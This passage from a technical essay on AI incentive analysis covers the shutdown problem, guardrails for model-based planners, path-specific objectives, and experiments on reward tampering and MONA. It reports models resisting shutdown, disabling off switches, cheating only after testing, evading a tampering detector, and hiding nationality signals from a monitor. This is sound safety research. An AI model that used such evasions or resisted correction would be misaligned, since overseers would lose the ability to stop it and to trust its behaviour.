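Carey and Everitt compare this with shutdown alignment, which requires only that the system shuts down when it should. A chatbot could meet that standard by manipulating its user, working out what the user really wants, and doing the opposite of what the user says. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the same chatbot would give a benefit of −1, whereas shutting down would give 0. They prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it does at least as well as shutting down under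 every change in the person's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance.

They then examine methods for making a system indifferent to its stop command. Utility indifference pays the system compensation when a stop comes, so that it plans as if none will. It may neglect equipment that only a shutdown would use, or build helpers that won't stop. Causal indifference has it prepare for both commands while ignoring its own influence on which one arrives:

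maximise E[work | do(no request)] + E[shutdown score | do(request)],

where the shutdown score is −k if the system keeps running and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the most convenient place to stack boxes in the ten-step example is in front of the button, and stacking them there saves enough time to earn 11 points. Holtman's planner compares 11 with the 10 points for leaving the button clear, so it stacks the boxes there and blocks the button as a side effect. Under causal indifference, blocking scores 11 − k because the planner would fail to stop on request, so the planner leaves the button clear whenever k is above 1. The diagram for this objective has no arrow D_1 → H but keeps the path from H to S, so the planner still has to be able to stop.

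Neither method guarantees vigilance. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which manipulating the operator also raises the system's ordinary score. In it, both kinds of indifferent system manipulate the operator, who then sometimes fails to request a needed stop, and the average benefit is −¼. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm imposes obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. It works by definition, but checking vigilance and caution requires the operator's true utility function, and they acknowledge that designers who had that function could simply optimise it.

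### From a motive to a catastrophe

In the ten-step example, blocking the button saves 1.5 points of work. Arguments for existential risk require the much stronger claim that advanced systems would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that neither the usual informal arguments nor two prominent theorems establish this claim.

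Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three easily confused claims: that something can help a system reach a goal, that the system is likely to pursue it, and that the system is likely to pursue it to a catastrophic degree. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

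The diagram supports the distinction, since the path block → press → work → cost shows only the first of these claims. A second path, block → harm to people → cost, could cancel the motive. If the cost function deducts more than 1.5 points for the harm, the planner does not block the button. The diagram can't show the size of the deduction, so anyone who claims that the planner will block the button must also argue that the second path is absent or has too little weight.

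Thorstad considers this a strong assumption to make about advanced systems, partly because language models show a good grasp of morality. When GPT-4o was told that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours for research. But the assumption is true by design for some planners, such as the robot arm with the goal photograph, whose cost function has no term for anyone's welfare. The arm isn't capable enough for this to be dangerous, but a more capable planner with the same kind of cost function would also disregard welfare. LeCun's architecture includes a cost on human pain, so whether the assumption holds there depends on how its cost terms are weighted and whether the world model predicts the pain.

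One theorem Thorstad examines is by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It assumes, among other things, that a system cares about the consequences of tampering with its stop button but not about the tampering itself. If such a system prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will reliably try to prevent a press. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the effect of a request to stop. A dog may want to eat something foul from the pavement and still drop it when told to. Similarly, a system may stop when a person urgently asks it to, because the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful and because the system may also care about respecting the request.

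The effect of a request in the ten-step example depends on the cost function. Suppose the operator announces at the start that they will certainly press the button after step five. If the cost counts only work, leaving the button alone earns 5 points and blocking it earns 9, so the announcement raises the gain from blocking from 1.5 points to 4. If the cost also deducts 20 points for the damage the operator may have in mind, and the planner assigns that damage probability p, blocking earns 9 − 20p, and the planner leaves the button alone if p is above 0.2. Thorstad's reply therefore works only if the diagram has both arrows of H ← wishes → C, or if the cost penalises disobedience directly.

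The other theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, concerns systems that learn their goals. It shows that if training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, most of those functions will favour avoiding shutdown in suitable new situations. Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible, since a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one. A causal influence diagram can't settle this disagreement because its cost function is specified in advance.

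Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence too thin. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad points out that no serious harm was at stake, that this was one task, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. The tests also don't show why the models avoided shutdown. With a planner, one could investigate this by deleting the button's effect from the planning model, searching again, and checking whether the planner still blocks the button.

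Thorstad worries that some remedies make systems less useful. One proposal trains a system to have no preference between runs of different lengths, so that it gains nothing by surviving longer. In one small gridworld, stepping on a button extends a run from two steps to five. An ordinary learner often presses it and collects both available coins. The trained system chooses at random between the short and the long run, however many coins the longer one offers. Whether that loss of usefulness is worth accepting depends on how likely dangerous resistance to shutdown is. Thorstad shows that particular arguments for a high probability are incomplete, but not that the probability is low.

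### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the opposite approach, which others had also suggested. It gives the system the primary goal of shutting itself down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes that limit its access to the outside world. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, and between the two is a simple button that shuts the system down. A system too weak to escape the inner sandbox does the useful work, while one with dangerous abilities escapes it, presses the button and shuts down.

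The designers have to give the system a separate way to trigger the stop button with each dangerous ability. For unrestricted internet access, they could set up a public website that shuts the system down as soon as it visits. For skill at manipulating people, they could shut the system down when it solves puzzles about what other people are thinking, provided the puzzles are easier than manipulating the operator.

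In the diagram, this design creates an instrumental control incentive on the button on purpose. But every other path to shutdown gets one too, including

decision → operator → shutdown → cost.

Suppose shutdown is worth 100 points, minus one for each step of delay. Reaching the button takes two steps, and frightening the operator into pulling the plug takes five. The planner presses the button and gets 98 points. If the inner sandbox is too strong for the planner to escape and reach the button, frightening the operator is still worth 95 points, far more than ten steps of useful work. Conitzer recognises that a system might be able to manipulate people but not leave the inner sandbox, and concludes that the sandbox would then be too strong. Other bad ways to bring about shutdown include blowing up the world or creating more AI systems to make sure that the shutdown succeeds.

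Holtman's design for protecting the planner's computer contains a similar trap, a honeypot button that earns the planner a large number of points. A planner that finds a way past the alarms around its computer should press this button first, which triggers an interlock. Holtman's planner presses the button for the points, and its planning world omits the fact that this will stop it, whereas Conitzer's system presses the button to stop, so its model of the button can be accurate.

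Conitzer's proposal also depends on what people do after a shutdown. They might study how the system got out, or they might just strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system to get their work done. If they keep strengthening the sandbox, the system may eventually have dangerous abilities and no easy way to reach the button. Even if the sandbox works for years, people may come to depend on the system, which could then find a way out and switch itself off.

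## Penalising influence or leaving it out of the objective

A designer who wants a planner not to influence its operator's opinions can add a penalty for that influence to the cost, or compute the cost so that the planner gains nothing from the influence. Both methods also apply to influence on the cameras and other sensors that supply the cost inputs. LeCun relies on penalties and wants them built in from the start.

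### LeCun's guardrails

The 2024 slides by LeCun ask for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers fine-tune a language model after it has learned to write, which makes dangerous output less likely but doesn't exclude it. In LeCun's design, if harm to people costs enough, the planner won't choose a plan in which it predicts such harm. Slides from July 2023 by LeCun (2023) already divide the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and a guardrail objective. With several guardrails, this can be written as

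C(s) = T(s) + λ₁G₁(s) + λ₂G₂(s) + …,

where T is the task objective, each G is a guardrail and each λ is its weight.

The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* quotes a 2025 LinkedIn post in which LeCun named some guardrails, including empathy and subservience to humans. He also included many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares these guardrails to the instincts that evolution hardwired into animals.

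In a 2026 interview reported by the Chinese-language news site 鉅亨網 in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, LeCun gives a fuller version. The planner simulates the possible action sequences, discards every one that breaks a safety constraint, and takes the remaining one that comes closest to the goal. LeCun says that this system cannot, by construction, break the constraints. Discarding unsafe sequences is stricter than using a weighted sum, in which a large enough gain on the task can outweigh any finite penalty. LeCun concedes that the designers may get the cost function wrong and the world model may predict badly, but argues that people can find and fix these failures, unlike a language model's hallucinations.

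A filter can therefore ensure that the planner never executes a plan that it predicts will reach a state the guardrail flags. Harm can still occur if the guardrail fails to flag a harmful state or the planner's predictions are wrong.

LeCun was just as confident in October 2026. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, including OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. LeCun answered that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes. Less than two weeks later, he said in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. But his explanation of the escapes doesn't show that guardrails are easy to write, because a planner whose cost function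 lacks a needed guardrail would also do exactly what its designers had asked.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that nobody knows how to write these terms. LeCun's 2022 paper describes the social ones in a few phrases, such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. To have something definite to examine, Byrnes fills in the details:

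1. A robot records video while it moves about at random.
2. People rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are happy, whether the robot has company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain.
3. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of these ratings, with pain counting against the other four.
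4. The designers freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

A planner with this cost could strap people into beds and keep them on morphine and heroin until they praise it deliriously. The scene might get full marks on the first four questions and register no pain. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is pretty likely and sees no strong reason to believe it wouldn't happen, but doesn't say that the planner would certainly do this.

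The planner's search makes such errors more likely to matter. The frozen network must evaluate scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic must estimate the cost of plans unlike any it has learned from. A search for the lowest cost will favour plans whose costs are underestimated. In another of Byrnes's examples, a robot finds that films of happy people lower its cost, starts editing its own films, and discovers that certain odd textures lower the cost further. Its plan affects the cost through the film, and nobody's happiness is on that causal path. Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening robot failed in a similar way on a small scale, when an intensive search led its arm to pull at the air.

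Other terms in LeCun's intrinsic cost can work against the guardrails. If a low battery raises the intrinsic cost, a robot has a reason to coax people into recharging it, or to make sure it can recharge without asking. Removing the battery term would not solve this, because a robot with the goal of designing a better solar cell would have similar reasons to gain control.

### Replies to Byrnes

One commenter replied that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's encodings, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make unfamiliar scenes easier to judge, but said people would then have to label encodings they may not understand. The encodings would also keep changing as the perception module learned, while the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed. The commenter suggested training separate networks to translate the encodings into text, and slowing the world model's learning, perhaps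 to a few changes in any five-year period, so that these networks and people could keep up.

Byrnes considers another fix, which is to penalise plans unlike anything the planner has seen. This might be the start of a solution, but the obvious versions would also stop the planner from learning or inventing anything.

LeCun's claim that the failures can be debugged is the closest he comes to a reply. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* gives the claim some support by noting that the planner searches explicitly, so people who can read its predicted states can check a plan for catastrophes before the planner carries it out. The claim is persuasive for low-level guardrails, because engineers can measure how close a knife comes to a hand, find the cases where the guardrail misjudges the distance, and correct them. It is less persuasive for guardrails about the operator's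 opinions, because an operator whom the planner has won over may not report a fault.

Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because people are sometimes kind, but doesn't treat this as proof. Byrnes also objects to leaving the problem until the end, because researchers could then complete, and perhaps publish, a recipe for a capable planner before anyone knows how to make one care about people.

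### What a penalty does to the diagram

Suppose that the designers could write the term they need. The household planner's cost was 12 − 6S − 5X, where S = 1 if the room is clean and X = 1 if the operator accepts the room as it is. Cleaning costs 6 and persuading the operator costs 7. With a penalty of 8X, the cost becomes

C = 12 − 6S − 5X + 8X = 12 − 6S + 3X.

Persuading now costs 15 and cleaning still costs 6, so the planner has a much stronger reason to clean. But the penalty has only added a path to the diagram. With P as the penalty, the paths through the operator are

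- decision → X → C
- decision → X → P → C.

The graphical test still shows that the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X, and the planner does have one here. If we keep the decision to clean but set X to 1, its value under persuasion, the cost rises from 6 to 9. Before the penalty, the same change reduced the cost from 6 to 1. The planner now benefits from preventing the operator's acceptance instead of gaining it.

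This makes a difference if the operator might change their mind unprompted. Suppose there is a one-half probability that the operator will look in and decide the room never needed cleaning. Cleaning then has an expected cost of 6 + ½ × 3 = 7.5. If the planner can lock the operator out for an extra cost of 1, cleaning behind a locked door costs 7, so it locks the door. Without the penalty, it would have no reason to. A hard constraint that X must be 0 in every predicted state would make matters worse, because every plan that leaves the door open would violate it.

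A penalty of exactly 5X would cancel the original term and leave 12 − 6S, so the planner would have no incentive on X. But to set it, the designers would have to know the total weight of X, including any indirect effects, such as a satisfied operator who might help with the next job. Designers who are unsure of the weight will tend to set the penalty too high as a precaution, which reverses the incentive.

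They could instead penalise the difference between X and what X would have been if the planner had done nothing. The operator's own change of mind would then add no penalty, and locking the door to prevent it would incur one. But the planner would also have a reason to prevent harmless influence. If seeing the clean room would persuade an operator who otherwise would not have accepted it, the planner could reduce its penalty by keeping the operator away.

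The planner also needs some way to measure X. Suppose that the designers install a microphone and a program that recognises persuasion, and that the penalty is 8 whenever the program raises an alarm. Suppose too that the planner can persuade the operator while cleaning, and that the operator won't change their mind unprompted. Cleaning in silence costs 6. Cleaning while persuading the operator costs 12 − 6 − 5 + 8 = 9. Covering the microphone adds 1 but avoids the penalty, which reduces the total to 2. The diagram now has the path decision → alarm → cost, and the penalty has given the planner an incentive to disable the microphone. If the program instead checks the planner's predictions for signs of persuasion, covering the microphone no longer helps, but the planner's search can still find forms of persuasion that the program misses.

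### Scoring only some of an action's effects

The alternative to a penalty uses the counterpart of the natural indirect effect. In the example of the online lecture, the natural direct effect is how much putting the lecture online would change the test results if attendance stayed at the level it would have had without the online lecture. For a planner with a protected variable Z, an action a and a default action ā, the natural direct effect on the cost is

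E[C with a and Z_ā] − E[C with ā and Z_ā],

where Z_ā is the value that Z would have under the default action. The second term is the same for every action, so the planner only has to minimise the first.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this idea to planning over many steps. They call the variables to be protected "delicate state". A variable is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify what the system's objective for it should be, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be subtle because no ranking of beliefs is acceptable, or because nobody trusts the designers to write one. The file that holds the cost parameters is subtle because, once the planner has altered it, it may no longer contain the penalty for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues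 also mention a share price, since deliberately influencing it may be illegal, and a score that other systems use to judge the planner.

At each step, the calculation goes like this:

1. The designers divide the state into the delicate part, Z, and everything else, S.
2. They choose a default action, and the planner assumes that it will follow its current policy afterwards.
3. The planner, or a separate program, forecasts how Z would develop after the default action.
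4. For each action it considers, the planner predicts S with Z set to this forecast, and computes the cost.
5. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

This removes the arrows into the later values of Z from the planner's action and from S, but keeps the arrows that start at Z. The planner therefore still takes the operator's mood into account when choosing an action. In the model it optimises, no path leads from its decision to Z, so it has no instrumental control incentive on Z. Omitting Z from the cost formula would not be enough, because Z may affect S, which affects the cost.

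For the household planner, suppose that the default action is to do nothing, and that the operator still has a one-half chance of accepting the room unprompted. The expected costs are:

| Plan | Original cost | With a penalty of 8X | Path-specific cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Clean and lock the door | 7 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Clean and talk the operator round | 1 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Only talk the operator round | 7 | 15 | 9.5 |

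With the original cost, the planner cleans and talks. With the penalty, it cleans behind a locked door. The path-specific cost gives it no reason to lock the door or to talk, but also no reason to keep quiet, because cleaning in silence and cleaning while talking have the same path-specific cost.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make the forecast in step 3. The most principled is to simulate what would happen to Z under a trusted policy. If that isn't possible, designers can write down a rule for how Z usually changes, or hold Z at its present value. Several earlier designs are versions of this method. The counterfactual design takes the first option, predicting the goal an operator would have given under a safe policy. Current-cost optimisation takes the third, holding the cost parameters at their present values, as does the recommender that Everitt and colleagues scored on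 a reader's original opinions.

### Barging and recommending

In the first, small experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a system has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round always earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and trying it achieves nothing while they are there. The system can barge the person into the river, which earns no points but clears the way. The person's position is the delicate state.

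A standard system barges the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10 points. Under a corrected score that deducts 11 points for barging, it gets −1. A system with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay where they are, so it predicts that the short way will remain blocked. It takes the long way and gets 1 point on either score.

Farquhar and colleagues then gave the system a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. It then took the short way, since the person was no longer there. It averaged 1.43 points on the original score and 0.9 on the corrected one. They consider this flexibility a strength, because a system that never took the short way after an accident would do worse on the corrected score. But the system takes advantage of an accident it has caused, and if it could help the person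 out of the river, this objective would give it no reason to do so.

The second experiment uses a simulated recommendation service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who click on a recommended article return more often, and all users become more interested in the kinds of article they see. The recommenders are small neural networks that learn to predict clicks. The simulation runs for 2,000 steps, and every 10 steps copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. This selection rewards networks that make their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not how often they returned, because they considered it acceptable to win people's loyalty with a good service.

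The experiment changed only the score that determined which networks to copy, computing it as if users' preferences had followed a forecast. It tested all three kinds of forecast, with a random recommender as the trusted policy. Across 100 runs, every version reduced preference drift, and the trusted-policy forecast did slightly better than the other two. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy hardly fell, loyalty changed about as much, and training took less than 15% longer.

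Preferences still drifted. Even the random recommender caused some drift, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it changes their preferences faster whether or not it gains from doing so. An earlier remedy, which moves each network to a different group of users at every step, slowed learning and therefore drift at first, but eventually made the networks more accurate, which increased the drift.

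### What the designers must know about the graph

The method needs a graph that separates the delicate state from everything else. The robot arm with the goal photograph has no such graph, because its world model predicts a single encoding of what the camera would show. To keep the arm from benefiting when it holds a print in front of the lens, the planner would have to predict the table's new state as if the camera's view were unobstructed, which requires a model that represents the table and the camera separately. Psychological states are harder still, since designers may have no direct way to observe an operator's beliefs.

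The designers also have to include every variable that needs protection. Suppose they protect the operator's acceptance of the room but overlook the operator's trust. If trust helps the planner meet its objective because a trusting operator interrupts less, the planner has an incentive to flatter the operator. The flattery may also make the operator accept the room.

Even with the correct graph, experiments can't always measure a path-specific effect. Suppose the planner's first action tidies the room. This makes later work easier, which should count, but it also changes the operator's opinion, which should not. Computing the objective therefore requires the cost when the room is tidy for the later work but still untidy as far as the operator is concerned, and no experiment can put a room in both states at once. The problem arises when some variable affects the cost both through a path that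 the objective keeps and through one that it cuts. (The 2022 paper, as printed, states this condition the wrong way round, but its example fits the version given here.) Problems with more than one step usually meet this condition.

A simulator can do the calculation because it can run both cases with the same random events and combine the results. A model-based planner already has a simulator in its world model, so the method suits it well, but the result is only as accurate as that model.

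An inaccurate forecast of the delicate state doesn't bring the incentive back, as long as the forecast doesn't depend on the planner's action. But it can make the planner useless. If the designers of the barging system had assumed that the person was always in the river, the system would have expected 10 points for the short way and kept trying to walk through the person.

Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. In the recommender experiment, users' preferences counted as delicate but their loyalty did not, although a service could also manipulate people into returning.

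### Side effects

In the household example, suppose talking also persuades the operator to move out of the way, which makes the cleaning quicker and reduces the cost by 0.5. Cleaning and talking then has a path-specific cost of 3, while cleaning in silence still has a cost of 3.5, so the planner talks. Talking also ensures that the operator accepts the room, although the planner gains nothing from this.

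Here, the impact incentive, which covers side effects as well as means, gives a different result from the instrumental control incentive. There is an impact incentive on X because every optimal plan makes the operator accept the room, while doing nothing would have left a one-half chance that they wouldn't. The graphical test allows for this incentive because both X and the cost are downstream of the decision in the real world, and cutting the arrow from the decision to X in the planning model doesn't change that. A penalty of 8X would have prevented this side effect, since cleaning and talking would then cost 8.5, more than cleaning in silence at 7.5, but it also makes the planner lock the door.

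A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as being unlikely to come to harm from behaviour not aimed at influencing it. They compare a variable that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Requiring a programmer to type "delete" before erasing a project similarly prevents accidental deletions but not deliberate ones.

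Extensive testing is needed to support a claim that a variable is stable, although a single counterexample can show that it is unstable. A system can also cause harm systematically as a side effect, even when the harm does not help it achieve its objective. If the articles that most interest a reader also radicalise people, a recommender whose objective leaves out its influence on opinions will still radicalise that reader.

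A file of cost parameters is probably stable, since a planner that has no use for the file is unlikely to rewrite it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable too, because people already withstand influences from many directions. This argument is weaker for an operator who works with one planner all day, since much of the influence on the operator comes from that planner.

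## Whether running systems behave as the diagrams predict

If the incentive analysis describes running systems correctly, a system should stop acting for the sake of a variable once designers cut every path from its decision through that variable to its objective. A capable optimiser should also eventually use a path left open if doing so would improve its objective.

The theorems support the first prediction more firmly than the second, because a missing path rules out an incentive, while an open path only makes one possible. If a system still took extra steps to tamper after the cut, either the graph would be wrong or the system would not be optimising the objective in the graph. A system that doesn't use an open path may have too little to gain from it, or may not have found it. Experimenters can tell these cases apart if they can work out the best policy separately. They also need to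 change one path and keep everything else the same, as the path-specific recommender experiment did.

### Learners whose actions someone overrides

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what learning algorithms do when something, such as a supervisor or a damaged motor, changes their actions between choice and execution. Their diagrams show the problem the algorithm solves, which can differ from the environment it runs in. Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong had shown to ignore interruptions, also ignores every other kind of override and settles on the policy that would be best without a supervisor. Its diagram therefore has no arrow from the supervisor's rule to the executed actions, and so no incentive to evade the rule. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that score best, take overrides into account,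 so their diagram includes the arrow.

In the main experiment, a program chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Honest work earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and cheating by exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 1 point more in either place. If the program enters reality, a supervisor first tests its policy in simulation. If the program cheats in that test, the supervisor aborts the real task and the program gets −3 points. One time in ten, the program ends up in the place it didn't choose. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The averages below follow from these scores.

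| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | cheats | tries to cheat, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, learning from its own intended next action | reality | cheats | tries to cheat, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, learning from the executed next action | simulation | cheats | tries to cheat, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | works honestly | cheats | 2.7 |

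An honest policy would average 1.8. Evolution strategies found the open path, learning to behave well during testing and cheat afterwards. Langlois and Everitt think the low-scoring algorithms are arguably preferable because their cheating is visible.

Ignoring changes to actions does harm in other situations. In two small gridworlds, Q-learning and the first kind of Sarsa left an off switch alone, but they also drank whisky that made their later moves unreliable. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Designers can get an agent to avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone by treating the whisky's effect as an event in the world and the supervisor's override as a change to the action. For a planner, this depends on which action engineers record in the world model's training data. The model learns that moves go wrong after whisky only if they record the intended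 action rather than the executed one.

### Moving the blocks that carry the feedback

In most simulations, the reward arrives through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect, so a system can't tamper with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform without this protection. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test with neural networks on that platform. In the test's three-dimensional world, the distance between two blocks encodes the feedback, and the system can push the blocks. Its task is to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then open a door to a large one worth 10.

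Their remedy starts with approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is for the long run. The system maximises only its next rating. In the experiments, a network that had learned from secure rewards acted as the supervisor. Decoupling adds a step in which the system draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other.

Suppose picking up an apple deserves a rating of 1, and pushing a block deserves 0 but adds 100 to the next rating. If the system receives a rating for the action it has just taken, pushing the block scores 100 and picking up the apple scores 1. If the rating is instead for an independently chosen action, and the system pushes the block half the time, the extra 100 is added to half the ratings of each action. Pushing the block then averages 50 and picking up the apple averages 51, so the system learns to prefer the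 apple.

| System | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

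The system in the last row gained nothing from disturbing the blocks but still did so in 6% of episodes, so the rate of accidents is roughly 6%. The systems with approval but no decoupling tampered with the blocks when they came across them on their way to the apples but didn't go looking for them, as one would expect of systems that optimise only one step.

The penalty left the path open, and the system used it. The detector had caught every episode of tampering by a separate, ordinary learner. But the system trained against the detector learned to nudge the two blocks in turn, a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

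The proof for decoupled approval assumes that tampering shifts all ratings in a state by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. A planner that talked its operator into approving of persuasion would violate it, because the ratings of persuasion would rise more than those of other actions.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, made a similar cut in two small language models, which did a task and then graded their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still gave a grade, but the reward was the true score. On one-sentence summaries, the grades exceeded the true scores by about 0.92 in the first condition and 0.55 in the second, so cutting the path from grade to reward reduced the inflation by about 0.37. Africa and Ting attributed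 the rest to overconfidence, which no incentive diagram would predict. On arithmetic and film reviews, where right answers are clear, inflation was near zero or negative with the path cut.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, derived a prediction from a diagram and then tested it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a path runs from each action through the later states to every later reward. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on all of them, and a system can use one step to set up a cheat that pays off at another. Under MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, each action maximises only

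immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. No path then leads from the action through later states or later rewards to what the system optimises. An incentive on the approval itself remains, so the system could still try to impress the overseer with a single action.

In one experiment, a language model earned points for writing valid test cases for a program, and then for writing a program that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial test cases. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. Training with MONA produced better programs, despite a lower measured reward.

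In another test, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances in a warmer or cooler tone depending on nationality. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. Changing only the nationality in the applications greatly reduced the model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change had no effect on the MONA model.

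Farquhar and colleagues then reopened the path. They replaced the overseer's forecast with the result of letting a frozen model make the decision, which created the path

action → rewritten text → frozen model's decision → outcome → approval.

I find this result the most convincing of the group because the hidden signalling disappeared when the path was removed and returned when it was restored.

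The remaining test is the closest to a planner. A robot in a gridworld earns 1 point for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The researchers computed the robot's policy by value iteration, which finds the best action in every state from the complete rules of the gridworld. With a long horizon, the robot blocks the camera's view and gets both blocks into the hole, since the point for a second block offsets the penalty for 100 steps. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, it pushes in one block as intended. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the approval, the robot needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some of these horizons were still short enough to prevent it from blocking the camera.

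MONA removes the incentive to plan a multi-step cheat, but it does not guarantee that the system will not carry one out. A short-sighted system can complete the first half of a cheat by chance and then have an incentive to finish it. A longer planning horizon also does not always produce a higher total reward. In one example by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

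### Open paths that learners use badly

*MONA* also reports a failed prediction. Two bidders competed in a series of auctions, and each could afford to pay more than the other in exactly half of them. Both would have gained by taking turns to win for a penny. During ordinary training they tried such deals, and at times signalled how much they could pay through tiny differences in their opening bids. But they eventually settled on bidding up to their limits, just as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the training set-up, which was more complicated than in the other tests.

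By contrast, a simulation in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) supports the prediction about open paths. In the simulation, a "child" can disable the "mother" who interrupts its rewards. The paper calculates that the child will disable her unless caring for her earns at least about 0.82 times as much as its own activity. In each condition with a stop request, the child frequently disabled her in all five training runs.

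Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found a learner that used an open path to its own disadvantage. The learner has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three needs that grow over time, gaining points when they fall and losing points when they rise. These points add up to the starting level of need minus the final level, so no policy can collect more than the starting level of 0.75. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 more point. Metoyer then added a button that resets all the needs.

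On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, pressing the button once or twice and still reaching the goal scores more than anything the program could do without reaching it. A standard learning algorithm mastered the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. The diagram correctly shows an incentive to press the button, but a system that followed the incentive properly would also have reached the goal. With a penalty of 0.1 points per press, the algorithm mastered the task in every run. A planner with an accurate model of the room would be much less likely to fail in this way, because it would compare stopping after a press with continuing to the goal.

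### Few tests on planners

Few experiments test these predictions on a planner with an explicit world model. The camera gridworld comes close, but its model is a complete and correct table of a tiny world. Recent experiments with learned world models mostly concern plans that exploit prediction errors, like the ones that led to the wrong side of the wall. They show that a search will use a path through the predicted state, but not what happens when designers remove a path through a sensor or an operator.

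A direct test would be to delete one such arrow from a learned planning model, run the search again, and compare what the old and new plans do in the real environment. Most current planners of this type don't allow this test because they encode the whole scene as a single representation, with no separate arrow to delete.

### What a trained system optimises

All these predictions assume that the system optimises the objective in the diagram. Uesato and colleagues show that the feedback a system receives in training is an unreliable guide to that objective. They trained two versions of their decoupled Q-learning on the same feedback, but the two versions need different diagrams. The version without a correction for asking about some actions more often than others tampered in 19% of episodes, compared with 12% for the corrected version. The researchers also describe a case in which the uncorrected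 version converges on tampering.

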